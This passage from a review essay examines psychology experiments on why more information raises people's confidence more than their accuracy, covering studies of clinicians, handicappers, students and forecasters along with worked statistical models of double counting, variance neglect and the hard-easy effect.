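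These results could have a simpler explanation, because the share with the least information always came first and had a flat price chart. The researchers varied the order and price trends of the other two shares, so comparing those two is fairer. The students' expected chances of winning nothing were 75% and 76% for these shares, which is not a significant difference. More material did make the students feel better informed, as their rating rose significantly from 5.2 to 5.7. The evidence that it made them more modest is much weaker.

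### Diagnosing a patient in three stages

Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, used Oskamp's method of presenting a case in stages. They tested 86 undergraduates at an American women's college, not clinicians. In the first experiment, each student diagnosed six imaginary patients. For each patient, the students saw one set of symptoms, chose from four illnesses and stated their confidence, from 25% to 100%. They then answered twice more, each time after seeing more symptoms.

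Hong and colleagues deliberately included useful cues, which Oskamp's file may have lacked. The first symptoms could fit all four illnesses, while the later ones were meant to tell them apart, and three physicians checked the cases. So the students should have become more accurate as they read on.

Accuracy did not change significantly. Average overconfidence rose from 15 points after the first stage to 19 after the second and 21 after the third, but this rise was not statistically significant either, and it was about a third the size of Oskamp's. The students made about 516 diagnoses at each stage, so chance alone could move the accuracy figure by about two points, and the study might easily have missed a small improvement. It therefore leaves both claims open.

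The students did become more likely to favor one illness over the others, although they weren't measurably better at picking the right one. After the first symptoms, they gave another illness as much confidence as their chosen one in 34% of cases. By the third stage, this had fallen to 20%.

Hong and colleagues found a much clearer effect from a different kind of information. Before the cases began, they randomly divided the students into three groups. One group received no background material, one studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes, and one kept a sheet throughout and could consult it at any time. The average overconfidence of each group, in percentage points, was:

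| Background material | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| Sheet for five minutes | 26 | 36 | 37 |
| Sheet throughout | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident at every stage. They were also about nine points less accurate than either of the other groups, even though they had just read correct information about the illnesses. Perhaps they half remembered it and matched symptoms to the wrong illness. The students who kept a sheet could check it, so the danger may lie in only partly remembering information, not simply in having little of it.

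In a second experiment, the same students diagnosed six new patients, but could now choose after each diagnosis whether to see more symptoms. The five-minute readers were no longer less accurate than the others, so their lower accuracy in the first experiment may have been due to chance. They were still 12 points more overconfident than the students who had no sheet and 19 points more overconfident than those who kept one. After the first diagnosis, they asked for more symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% for each of the other groups.

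General information about illnesses made the students more confident and less interested in information about the patient. This loss of interest suggests a drawback that the older experiments could not show, because their judges received every instalment whether they wanted it or not. The study needs repeating, because Hong and colleagues registered their plans and hypotheses only after collecting and analysing the data.

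Practising doctors might behave differently from undergraduates, but their confidence matters in similar ways. *Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare* (2026), a review of research on clinicians, reports that confidence affects how often they order tests, give medication and refer patients. It also reports that some factors change their confidence but not their accuracy, which can leave them overconfident or underconfident. If early reading made a doctor too sure of a wrong diagnosis, she might not order the test that would correct it.

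### The results side by side

We can't tell from these studies how often extra information has this effect in ordinary work, because researchers often look for situations in which confidence and accuracy diverge. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* describes this practice in research on perception, where people judge what they see or hear. Confidence in such tasks typically follows accuracy, but psychologists have devised many ways to raise confidence while accuracy stays the same or falls, hoping to learn how people decide how confident to be. Many such experiments could exist even if confidence and accuracy usually rise together.

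The judges were also mostly students. Apart from Oskamp's eight clinicians, only the handicappers and the football experts had much experience with the kind of prediction they were making. Percentages in the table's last column are probabilities the judges stated.

| Study | Judges | Amount of information | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | 8 clinical psychologists, 24 students | 1 → 4 parts of a case file | 26.0% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 52.8% |
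| Slovic | 8 handicappers | 5 → 40 variables | 17% → 17% | 19% → over 30% |
| Tsai and colleagues, football study | College football experts | 6 → 30 measures per team | 63% → 67% | 68% → 79% |
| *The illusion of knowledge* | People predicting basketball games | Statistics → statistics and team names | Fell | Rose among fans |
| Davis and colleagues | MBA students | Company data → company data and news | Fell | Rose, even when the news was redundant |
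| Oehler and colleagues | 196 business students | Price chart and returns → these plus accounts and company details | No difference | Ranges no narrower; feeling of being informed 4.0 → 5.7 out of 10 |
| Hong and colleagues, first experiment | 86 undergraduates | 1 → 3 sets of symptoms | No significant change | Overconfidence 15 → 21 points, not significant |

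## Why does confidence rise when accuracy does not?

Psychologists have proposed at least six reasons why extra information might make people more confident without making them more accurate. One reader could make several of these mistakes with the same file, so evidence for one explanation isn't necessarily evidence against another. Harvey (1997) reviewed the research and concluded that no single theory explained everything that influences confidence. Nearly thirty years later, Rahnev also found several mechanisms at work in experiments on perception.

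### Counting the same evidence twice

People often predict the outcome that best matches what they know, and the better the match, the more confident they are. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who reads a description that fits the stereotype of a librarian and confidently predicts that the person described is a librarian, even if the description has little detail or is out of date. They call this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity.

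Tversky and Kahneman report that people tend to be more confident in predictions from redundant cues. Suppose a recruiter looks at an applicant's marks in algebra, geometry and statistics. The three marks will usually agree, so the applicant seems easy to assess. If the recruiter instead looks at one mark, a work sample and a reference, they will often conflict. But when each item is equally informative on its own, the mixed set allows a more accurate prediction, because its items are less likely to share the same error.

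A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much confidence and accuracy could differ. Two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win a race. Each cue equals +0.3 if A will win and −0.3 if B will, plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A judge averages all the cues and picks A if the result is above zero.

With one cue, the judge is right unless the noise pushes the cue to the wrong side of zero. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The cue's average lies 0.3 standard deviations from zero, so the judge is right Φ(0.3) = 62% of the time.

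Averaging more cues cancels some of the noise. If the noise in each cue were independent, the average of k cues would have a standard deviation of 1/√k. It would still be centred 0.3 from zero, or 0.3√k standard deviations, so accuracy would be Φ(0.3√k).

But suppose the noise in any two cues has a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because one muddy race spoiled several of a horse's statistics at once. The sum of k cues then has a variance of k from the cues themselves, plus 0.3k(k − 1) from pairs of cues that err together. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, which is (1 + 0.3(k − 1))/k. The judge's true accuracy is therefore

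Φ(0.3 / √((1 + 0.3(k − 1))/k))

A judge who wrongly assumes that the cues are independent still expects Φ(0.3√k).

| Cues | Equivalent number of independent cues | True accuracy | Accuracy the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 69% | 83% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 70% | 91% |
| 40 | 3.1 | 70% | 97% |

The variance of the average never falls below 0.3, however many cues the judge collects, so accuracy can't pass 71%. Going from 5 cues to 40 raises accuracy by about three percentage points, far too little to detect in Slovic's 40 races. The last column is the success rate the judge would forecast before looking at any race. If he instead gave a probability for each race, still making the same wrong assumption, his average confidence would rise from about 79% with 5 cues to about 96% with 40.

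Few real judges become that sure, but people may allow for some of the overlap. If the judge assumes a correlation of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3, he expects 73% accuracy with 6 cues and 80% with 30, but his true accuracy is only 68% and 70%. His overconfidence therefore grows from 5 points to 10. In Tsai and colleagues' study, football experts' overconfidence grew from 5 points to 12 as they also went from 6 measures to 30. The model's numbers are invented, so the resemblance shows only that partial double counting could produce an effect of about the right size.

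The MBA students who forecast company earnings provide more direct support, because redundant news made them more confident and less accurate. Accuracy never falls in the table, where every cue overlaps equally with every other, but it can fall if the extra items all repeat one cue. Suppose a judge with five independent cues is right 75% of the time, then reads four articles that each repeat the first cue exactly. If he treats all nine items as independent and averages them, he expects to be right 82% of the time, but his accuracy drops to 69% because the first cue counts five times.

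Treating related evidence as independent, and so counting it twice, can't fully explain the rise in confidence. Tversky and Kahneman observe that psychologists who conduct selection interviews are often confident in their predictions even though they know the research showing how fallible interviews are. Their confidence may come from how coherent their picture of the applicant is, whatever they believe about the evidence behind it. Double counting also doesn't explain why Slovic's handicappers ranked horses less consistently when they had more variables.

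### Strong evidence and reliable evidence

A letter of recommendation may be very warm even if its writer hardly knows the applicant. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin called the warmth of such a letter its strength and the credibility of its writer its weight. Tversky summarised their studies in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), and the studies led to the 1992 paper *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They argued that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight. This would make people overconfident when evidence is strong but unreliable, and underconfident when it is reliable but points only moderately in one direction.

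Tversky and Kahneman had already illustrated the problem with an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour and one-third another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. The second person should be more confident that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball doubles the odds, because it is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn as from a mostly white one, and each white ball halves them. The odds are therefore 2³ = 8 to 1 for the small sample and 2⁴ = 16 to 1 for the large one. Most people nevertheless find the small sample more convincing, because 80% of its balls are red, compared with 60% in the large one.

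In another study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read accounts of student teachers each giving a single practice lesson. Some rated the quality of the lesson against a comparison group, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The ratings and predictions were identical. A single lesson is weak evidence of how well someone will teach in five years, so the predictions should have been much closer to average.

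If this explanation is right, a thick file should leave its readers underconfident, because more information usually means more weight, which people supposedly undervalue. In experiments with large samples of balls, people were indeed underconfident, moving their odds far less than they should have. For the explanation to fit Oskamp's result, the extra pages must also have made the evidence seem stronger. That is plausible if each page gave his readers a more definite idea of Joseph Kidd without helping them much with the questions.

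Extra information that supports neither answer can even lower confidence. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, participants estimated the chance that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. When they knew only that 70% of the group were engineers, they said 70%. After reading a description that fitted both professions equally well, they said 50%, although the description gave them no reason to change their estimate.

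Tversky reports a study in which participants predicted how they and someone they had just met would play a series of prisoner's dilemma games, where each player chooses whether to cooperate. They were significantly overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves, although they had far more information about themselves. In *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) found that strength and weight affected trading, prices and wealth in laboratory markets, as well as confidence.

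Rahnev favours a closely related explanation, "variance neglect", for most of the perception experiments in which confidence and accuracy differ. On this account, viewers fail to notice that large values are easier to get by chance when the evidence is more variable. Suppose the evidence in a viewer's mind averages 1 unit towards the right answer, with a standard deviation of 1. In another condition, both figures are 2. Accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%, in both conditions. But if the viewer says "sure" whenever the evidence exceeds 2 units in either direction, he will say it on 16% of trials in the first condition and 52% in the second.

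Shekhar and Rahnev looked for this mechanism in artificial neural networks, whose internal evidence researchers can inspect. They used three network designs and three ways of making both possible answers look stronger. In every case, greater variance in the internal evidence raised confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. It is unclear whether people behave the same way with case files. In earlier experiments with people, viewers adjusted for large differences in variance, though not fully.

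### Using fewer cues than one thinks

A judge's accuracy depends on the cues he uses, but his confidence may depend on the cues he believes he uses. If these differ, extra information can affect his confidence without changing his answers much. With independent cues like those in the model above, a judge who uses three cues is right 70% of the time. If he believes he is using thirty, he expects to be right 95% of the time.

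To find out which cues a judge uses, researchers collect his ratings of many cases and look for the formula that reproduces them best:

rating = b₁ × cue 1 + b₂ × cue 2 + … + remainder

If most of the weights (the b's) are close to zero, the judge could have given nearly the same ratings without the cues they apply to. For example, a formula of this kind described the weighting used by the stock market analysts in Heuer's chapter better than their own explanations did.

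Experts can describe complicated methods. Fischhoff and Slovic cite a study of foreign affairs analysts at the US State Department, whose explanations combined many variables with delayed and nonlinear effects. The researchers thought that no single quantitative work in the social sciences could begin to test most of these explanations. One of the two psychologists also took a broker's course in reading stock charts, which covered 83 cues in eight sessions. The instructor still had many more to teach when it ended.

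However, a formula can make an expert seem to use fewer cues than he does. In the model with correlated cues, a formula with five cues would reproduce 77% of the variation in the ratings of a judge who averages all 40. The five cues share much of their information with the other 35, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the judge ignored most of the cues.

Some judges also respond to the additional cues. Knowing the team names made the basketball fans' predictions less accurate. The handicappers became less consistent as they received more variables, which suggests that the extra variables affected their rankings, if only by adding noise. This explanation works best when extra information barely changes the answers, and the link to confidence remains an inference.

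### Fitting the facts to a first impression

An expert who forms a view early may treat later information as support for it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that people become overconfident because they rely more on evidence for their chosen answer than on evidence against it. This could happen while they search their memories, if a tentative preference steers the search, or afterwards, when they review the evidence and decide how sure they are.

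Even a small bias can add up. Suppose a judge is 60% confident after the first page (odds of 3 to 2), and the next five pages contain nothing relevant. If he reads each of them as favouring his answer by 5 to 4, his odds rise to 1.5 × 1.25⁵, or about 4.6 to 1. His confidence is now 82%, but his accuracy has not changed. He also sees less and less reason to change his answer, which would fit the way Oskamp's judges changed their answers less often as they read more.

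Facts can often be interpreted to fit a tentative guess. Fischhoff and Slovic point out that when share prices rise after good economic news, market analysts say investors responded to it, and when prices fall, they say investors had already allowed for it. Fischhoff's earlier experiments found that people who know how a historical event turned out overestimate how likely they would have been to predict it. He and Slovic think that people quickly reinterpret everything else they know about the event to fit the outcome, without realising how much they have done so. These people start from a known outcome, though, which isn't quite the same as starting from a tentative guess.

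Perception research can test the extreme claim that confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer. In Rahnev's simulation, a viewer chooses which of two circles contains more dots. One always has 100, while the other has 80 in an easy condition and 99 in a hard one. The viewer is right 83% of the time in the easy condition and 52% in the hard one. If confidence ignored the circle not chosen, the viewer would be highly confident on 43% of hard trials and 27% of easy ones, but real people are less confident when the task is hard.

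A comparison of 13 models of confidence across three experiments ranked the model in which people ignore opposing evidence twelfth, eleventh and second. These results make it less likely that one-sided weighing is a general feature of how people form confidence. However, people may still give opposing evidence too little weight without ignoring it, and judging dots takes much less interpretation than reading a life history.

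Clinging to first impressions doesn't explain the handicappers' results especially well either. It should have made their answers stable, but their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more variables. They may have formed a different first impression each time, but we can't tell from Slovic's experiment.

### When thoughts agree or come easily

Asher Koriat later developed a "self-consistency" model, in which people answer a question by bringing a handful of considerations to mind and choosing the answer that most of them favour. Their confidence depends on how well the considerations agree. This is often sensible, but agreement is a poor sign that the answer is right when the considerations share a source, such as a stereotype or a misleading page in a file, rather than coming from different ones.

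Suppose each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring the more tempting option. A person who goes with the majority of three considerations chooses that option 78% of the time. With seven, the figure rises to 87%. The person's choices become more predictable, but if the tempting option is right on only half the questions, accuracy is 50% in both cases. Someone who believes that each consideration has a 70% chance of being right will still expect accuracy to rise from 78% to 87%.

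Confidence can also come from fluency, the feeling that something is easy to think about. Rahnev describes an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people were more confident that they would remember words in large type, although type size had virtually no effect on how many they recalled. In a study by Gill and colleagues that is much more like Oskamp's, people with a richer mental picture of someone were more confident in predicting that person's answers to a questionnaire about self-image and sexual history, but were no more accurate.

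Psychologists think that more detail about a person increases confidence by making that person easier to think about. Gill's result doesn't establish this, because the participants may have thought that more detail was more useful. Ease is also an odd explanation for the handicappers' confidence, since forty variables are harder to think about than five. Rahnev finds that the time people take to answer, a possible measure of ease, follows confidence in some experiments and accuracy in others.

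Feeling that they understand a case doesn't always make people overprecise, either. Business students in an experiment by Oehler and colleagues felt better informed when they received more material about a share, but the price ranges they gave were just as wide.

### Theories that nobody tests

If people found out promptly when they were wrong, these errors should not last long. Einhorn and Hogarth argued in 1978 that ordinary experience often fails to correct confidence, because people find it hard to seek out information that could disprove their ideas. In their model of judgements that lead to action, confidence depends on how often people receive good and bad news about their decisions and how important that news is.

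A recruiter can see most of her hires succeed even if her judgement is worthless. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would do the job well and she chooses 20 at random. About 14 of those 20 will succeed, and she may credit her skill. She won't find out that about 56 of the 80 people she rejected would have succeeded too.

Fischhoff and Slovic's remaining experiments show how little preparation people need to feel able to do a task. Some volunteers judged handwriting, ulcers, horse races and children's drawings without seeing any practice examples. Their confidence averaged 62% to 65% on all four tasks, although their accuracy ranged from 40% (with three horses to choose from) to 57%. People who had studied examples of the horse races or drawings were about as confident.

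In the drawings task, volunteers had to decide whether small sketches came from Europe or Asia. One version warned them that this might be impossible and invited them to answer 50% throughout if they felt totally uncertain. Only 6 of 76 did so, and average confidence was only about five points lower than without the warning.

Another task really was impossible, because Fischhoff and Slovic generated the election results and local voting records at random. They asked people to predict the next winner from a poll of the same precincts. The correct odds on any prediction were 1:1, but the median odds people gave ranged from 2:1 to 5:1 across groups, equivalent to 67% to 83% confidence.

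Extra cues make it easier to find a worthless rule that fits the past. A precinct that votes at random has a 1 in 16 chance of backing the winner in all four of four past elections. The chance that at least one precinct does so is about 40% with eight precincts and 72% with twenty. Yet volunteers who knew the past winners gave median odds of 2 to 1 with both eight and twenty precincts. Those who didn't know the winners were less confident with more precincts, giving odds of 5 to 1 with eight and 2.5 to 1 with twenty. Fischhoff and Slovic still thought that chance patterns could create undue confidence, but concluded that people can become overconfident without finding any.

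The researchers suspected that some volunteers were testing their rules on the same samples they had used to form them. A volunteer might decide that certain handwriting samples look American, work out what they have in common, and then feel reassured because the rule fits those samples. Learning the correct answers could have exposed the mistake, but in everyday life such feedback often arrives late or is ambiguous enough to explain away.

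Even feedback that contains no useful information can change confidence. In an experiment that Rahnev describes, researchers falsely told people that they had done better or worse than others during training. This affected their confidence in the later test, but not their accuracy.

A lack of feedback explains why people stay overconfident better than it explains why they become more overconfident as they read. The volunteers in the drawings study were overconfident before they had studied any examples, whereas Slovic's handicappers became overconfident only as they received more variables. A lack of feedback can contribute to that rise only by leaving some other error, such as double counting, uncorrected.

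### Telling the explanations apart

Most experiments add information, which can simultaneously increase the overlap between cues, give people a richer picture and offer more chances to defend a first impression. Changing one of these at a time would better show which of them raises confidence. Researchers could give readers an exact copy of an article they have already seen and tell them it is a copy. This warning should prevent a rise in confidence if people mistake repetition for new evidence, but not if familiarity makes the story feel easier and therefore truer. To test whether people neglect reliability, researchers could keep a report's wording the same and change only what readers learn about its source.

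Testing the effect of first impressions requires readers who start with different ideas about the same facts. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) reports three experiments with a suitable design. Some people estimated an uncertain quantity before seeing an adviser's estimate, while others saw the adviser's estimate first. Researchers could adapt this design to a case file by giving half the readers a tentative diagnosis before they start reading. If readers fit later facts to an early idea, those who start with the diagnosis should become sure of it faster than the others, even when it is wrong.

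## When does more information improve judgement, and is the effect partly an artefact?

More information can also make people less overconfident. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) asked some participants for a lower and an upper limit on each of a set of similar quantities, with a 90% chance that the true value lay between them. The limits were too close together, as in earlier studies, but this overconfidence fell as participants received more information.

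### Asking for a range

Overconfidence fell because the participants' predictions became more accurate and they set their limits further apart. Suppose a man's estimates of house prices have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10,000, and he sets his 90% limits £8,000 either side of each estimate. His ranges contain the true price 58% of the time, so he is overconfident by 32 points. With more information, the standard deviation falls to £8,000, and he widens his limits to £10,000 either side. His ranges now contain the price 79% of the time, so his overconfidence falls to 11 points.

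An ideal judge would have narrowed his ranges from £16,400 either side to £13,200, because better information leaves less room for error. The man in the example widened his, but they had been so narrow that the change helped him.

Peterson and Pitz went on to ask why people with more information give wider ranges when others in the same position say they are surer. *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information* (1988) distinguished people's uncertainty about the possible values of a quantity from their confidence that a particular prediction is right. In four experiments, both uncertainty and confidence rose with the amount of information. This makes little statistical sense, because if more values are plausible, any one prediction is less likely to be close.

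Peterson and Pitz suggest that people use information differently to answer the two questions. Suppose someone is predicting the margin of a football game. If she has to give a range, she thinks of results that the facts could lead to, such as a 20-point win because the attack is strong or a narrow defeat because the quarterback is injured, so each new fact can widen the range. If she has to say how likely her prediction is to be right, she looks for signs that it should be good, and having a lot of facts is an obvious one.

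Oskamp, Slovic and Tsai's team all asked judges how sure they were of an answer. On this account, that question makes people respond to the amount of information, so the researchers might have found much less growth in overconfidence if they had asked for ranges instead. But ranges don't always widen with more information, and in the experiment by Oehler and colleagues they stayed about the same width.

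In the 1988 experiments, confidence rose most when the same people worked with different amounts of information. People who have just worked with five variables will notice that forty is a lot more, a comparison that people who only see forty can't make. Some of the rise in Oskamp's and Slovic's experiments may therefore come from the contrast between stages. The effect would still be real, since a clinician with a growing file experiences the same contrast.

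### People who look for longer

*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reports three studies in which people decided how much information to gather. In the first, 183 people saw a few dozen objects, such as balls in four colours, scattered over a screen for four seconds at a time. They could look again as often as they liked before judging which type was most common. On average they looked nearly six times, got 72% right and were 69% confident. People who looked more often were more accurate (a correlation of 0.42), more confident (0.25) and somewhat better calibrated.

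Haran and colleagues tested whether people who looked more often were simply better at the task. They used a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to weigh new evidence against a favoured belief and to spend enough time on a problem. High scorers looked more often and did better, but when a second study fixed the number of looks, they did no better than anyone else. Their earlier advantage probably came from the extra information they had seen rather than from greater skill in using it.

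The second study randomly assigned 220 people to look two, five or eight times:

| Looks | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0% | 55.7% | −5.3 |
| 5 | 71.7% | 63.7% | −8.0 |
| 8 | 71.0% | 70.1% | −0.9 |

The first three extra looks raised accuracy by nearly eleven points. The next three raised confidence by more than six points but did not raise accuracy. This appears to support the strong claim, although people who looked five times were underconfident, and the average confidence of those who looked eight times almost exactly matched their accuracy. Haran and colleagues think fatigue may have held accuracy back. With about 73 people in each group, chance could also have hidden a real gain in accuracy of several points.

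The same 220 people gave ranges that should have contained the total number of objects 80% of the time but did so only about 40% of the time. Neither this success rate nor the width of the ranges changed clearly with the number of looks. So after looking at the same screens, these people were underconfident by one measure and overconfident by about 40 points by another.

In the third study, 200 people predicted ten professional American football games from one week of a past season. They could ask for facts such as each team's record and injuries. In the six games that the team with the better record won, people who asked for more facts tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.31). In the other four games, which were upsets, they tended to predict worse (−0.50).

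People who used the facts sensibly were bound to be wrong about most upsets. Information would have looked very helpful in a week with one upset and harmful in a week with seven. Ten games are far too few to show how useful such facts normally are.

### Which information helps

Heuer thought that the value of new information depends on what it does to an analyst's "mental model", meaning the analyst's beliefs about which variables matter and how they are related. In the CIA chapter, he divides new information into four types. Suppose an analyst has to judge whether an army is about to attack. She might receive:

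- more detail about a variable she is already considering, such as extra photographs of a tank column she has counted
- an additional variable, such as the price of bread in a garrison town
- a better value for an important variable, such as the news that the column has 400 tanks and not 40
- a better understanding of which variables matter, such as the discovery that this army moves its field hospitals before a real attack but never before an exercise

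Heuer expected better values for the variables and a better model to improve accuracy. He thought extra detail and additional variables would do little for accuracy but would raise confidence, because so much data would seem to support the conclusion.

Several experiments fit this scheme. Slovic's handicappers became no more accurate when they received more variables. Information about what matters helps only if people can learn from it. Fischhoff and Slovic's volunteers could work out from solved examples which features of handwriting matter, but they learned little from examples of stocks and horse races.

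The scheme is less useful for predicting what effect a new report will have. Heuer says that additional variables have a negligible effect on accuracy when they don't significantly influence the analyst's judgement, which is almost true by definition. Some additional variables change judgements, and an analyst may not know in advance which ones will. Heuer also based the four types on his interpretation of other people's research and didn't test them himself.

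Heuer's distinction between data-driven and conceptually driven analysis implies more generally that better data helps most when analysts already agree on how to interpret it. He puts much current political reporting in the conceptually driven group, even though new reports arrive all day. The analyst has to explain an unexpected event from an incomplete first account, with little to go on except beliefs about how that country works. If those beliefs are wrong, more reports may not correct them, because people tend to overlook or explain away what doesn't fit.

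Heuer recommends that analysts work more like doctors, who think of several possible illnesses and then order tests that would distinguish them. A test chosen this way is more likely to be diagnostic than whatever information happens to arrive next. Choosing information this way doesn't guarantee better judgement, however. The students in Hong and colleagues' experiment saw symptoms meant to distinguish four illnesses and still made no measurable progress.

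### Fields with regular feedback

People can improve a mental model only if they find out when it was wrong. Plous reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service all get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. He contrasts weather forecasters, who were almost perfectly calibrated when they predicted rain or snow, with physicians, who were substantially overconfident that their patients had pneumonia.

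Feedback may not be the only reason forecasters are less overconfident than doctors. Forecasters routinely give probabilities, and they judge similar events every day. A doctor who overestimates the chance of pneumonia may also be erring on the side of treating it. The comparison also concerns how overconfident these experts are in general, not how one more satellite image changes a forecaster's confidence. But it does show that experts can work with a great deal of data without becoming overconfident.

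### Are the questions just hard?

Some psychologists suspect that much overconfidence comes from the way researchers choose questions and analyse answers. This could explain why judges are overconfident at a given moment without explaining why the same judges become more overconfident about the same questions as they read more.

The hard-easy effect is the most familiar of these objections. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that, on two-choice questions, overconfidence is greatest when people are close to guessing, as Oskamp's judges were. Overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises towards 80%, and beyond that people often become underconfident. In one of their experiments, which Plous describes, people predicted whether stocks would rise or fall and were 65% confident but right 47% of the time.

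This pattern is partly arithmetic. When confidence can only run from 50% to 100%, someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident on average, and someone who is always right can't be overconfident. Luck also contributes. Suppose a woman has a 75% chance of being right on every question, and always says 75%. She takes four tests of 20 questions and gets 13, 15, 15 and 17 right. She looks 10 points overconfident on the test that seems hardest and 10 points underconfident on the one that seems easiest, although her confidence always matched her chance of being right.

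Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that this happens to nearly everyone. If d is accuracy on a test and f is average confidence, overconfidence is f − d, and across tests

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

A negative covariance means that overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. The effect appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle then imagines judges whose private probability t for each answer is perfectly calibrated, but who add a random error with variance σ² when they report it. These judges show the hard-easy effect as long as σ² is smaller than the average of t(1 − t). If t is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, that average is 0.167, well above the estimates of σ² from real data, which lie between 0.015 and 0.03. Even people whose confidence has nothing to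 do with the questions show the effect, so Merkle concludes that we can't use it to learn how people form their confidence.

Whatever its cause, the hard-easy effect predicts the wrong change over time. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) collected results from 95 sets of two-choice questions that researchers had not drawn at random. Overconfidence was about 7 percentage points lower for each extra 10 points of accuracy. At that rate, Oskamp's judges, who gained 1.8 points of accuracy, should have become about one point less overconfident, but their overconfidence rose by 18 points. The football experts gained four points of accuracy, so their overconfidence should have fallen by about three points, but it rose by seven. The rate is only a rough guide here, because it describes differences between sets of questions and because Oskamp's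 questions had five options rather than two.

Juslin and colleagues also estimated how much of the hard-easy effect remains after correcting for the ends of the scale and for luck. To correct for luck, they split each data set in two and measured accuracy in one half and overconfidence in the other. In 17 of their own data sets, the two corrections together cut the effect from 6.3 points of overconfidence per 10 points of accuracy to 2.0, which was no longer statistically significant. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that errors can build up when the corrections are combined.

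### Are the ratings just noisy?

Another objection is that random error in people's ratings can make them seem overconfident when they are not. Suppose a man judges probabilities perfectly but records them carelessly. Some of the answers he marks as 100% certain are ones he was only 85% sure of, so fewer than 100% of them turn out to be right. This effect, which statisticians call regression, makes him seem overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom.

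In *Confidence in judgment*, Harvey (1997) replied that psychologists who make this argument seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what the original researchers wanted to explain. The reply is somewhat persuasive for the experiments in which judges received more information. Oskamp compared average confidence with accuracy over all the answers, and averaging cancels out most upward and downward errors.

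Random errors don't cancel near the end of a scale. On Oskamp's scale, a reader who knew nothing should have said 20%, which was also the lowest figure allowed. If his ratings contain random error with a variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 points), the figure Juslin and colleagues estimate for two-choice questions, his average rating will be about 26%, because he can err upwards but not downwards. Random error alone would then make him about 6 points overconfident, and Oskamp's judges were only 7 points overconfident after the first instalment.

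Noise can therefore account for much of the gap at the start. It could account for the 25-point gap at the end only if it grew as the judges read, until their ratings were close to random. Ratings scattered evenly between 20% and 100% would average 60%, and the judges averaged 53%. But there is no obvious reason why reading about Joseph Kidd would make the judges so much less accurate at reporting their own confidence.

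### Are the questions misleading?

The objection about misleading questions is the most serious of the three. People often answer general-knowledge questions with rules of thumb, such as "the more famous city is the larger one". These rules work fairly well in ordinary life, and people's confidence may roughly match how often they work. But quiz writers like surprising facts, so their quizzes include too many cases in which the rules fail, and people get more answers wrong without becoming less confident.

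To avoid this, researchers can define a whole population, such as every German city with more than 100,000 people, and draw questions from it at random. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 sets of questions drawn this way with the 95 others:

| | Other questions | Randomly drawn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |

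Griffin and Tversky had objected that randomly drawn questions cause less overconfidence only because they are easier. Juslin and colleagues answered by comparing equally hard sets of selected and random questions, on which people got 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones. Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole difference, but random selection didn't remove all of the overconfidence. Harvey had reached a similar view three years earlier.

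Juslin and colleagues limit their conclusion to two-choice general-knowledge questions. They accept that people are more overconfident when they give ranges, and that biased thinking may affect other tasks. Plous cites experiments by Lee Ross and others in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about everyday matters rather than obscure trivia. The participants predicted their own behaviour and other people's, and were overconfident by about 10 to 15 points.

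Misleading questions can explain both the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy and its growth. Although Oskamp's 25 questions stayed the same throughout, the gap could still grow because each new part of a file can make a "seductive" wrong option more tempting. To test this, a researcher could list every suitable fact about a person's life, draw questions from the list at random and repeat the experiment. If misleading questions caused the growth, accuracy should now rise along with confidence.

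This explanation works less well for Slovic's races, because nobody wrote them to be surprising. The handicappers became overconfident only when they had more than their first five variables. If the choice of races caused this, the 40 races would have to have been typical on those five variables but misleading on the other 35. That could happen by chance in a sample of 40, but it would be an odd coincidence. The football games that Tsai and colleagues used also came from real seasons, and in that study accuracy rose slightly while confidence rose faster.

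### Clinicians' confidence across many studies

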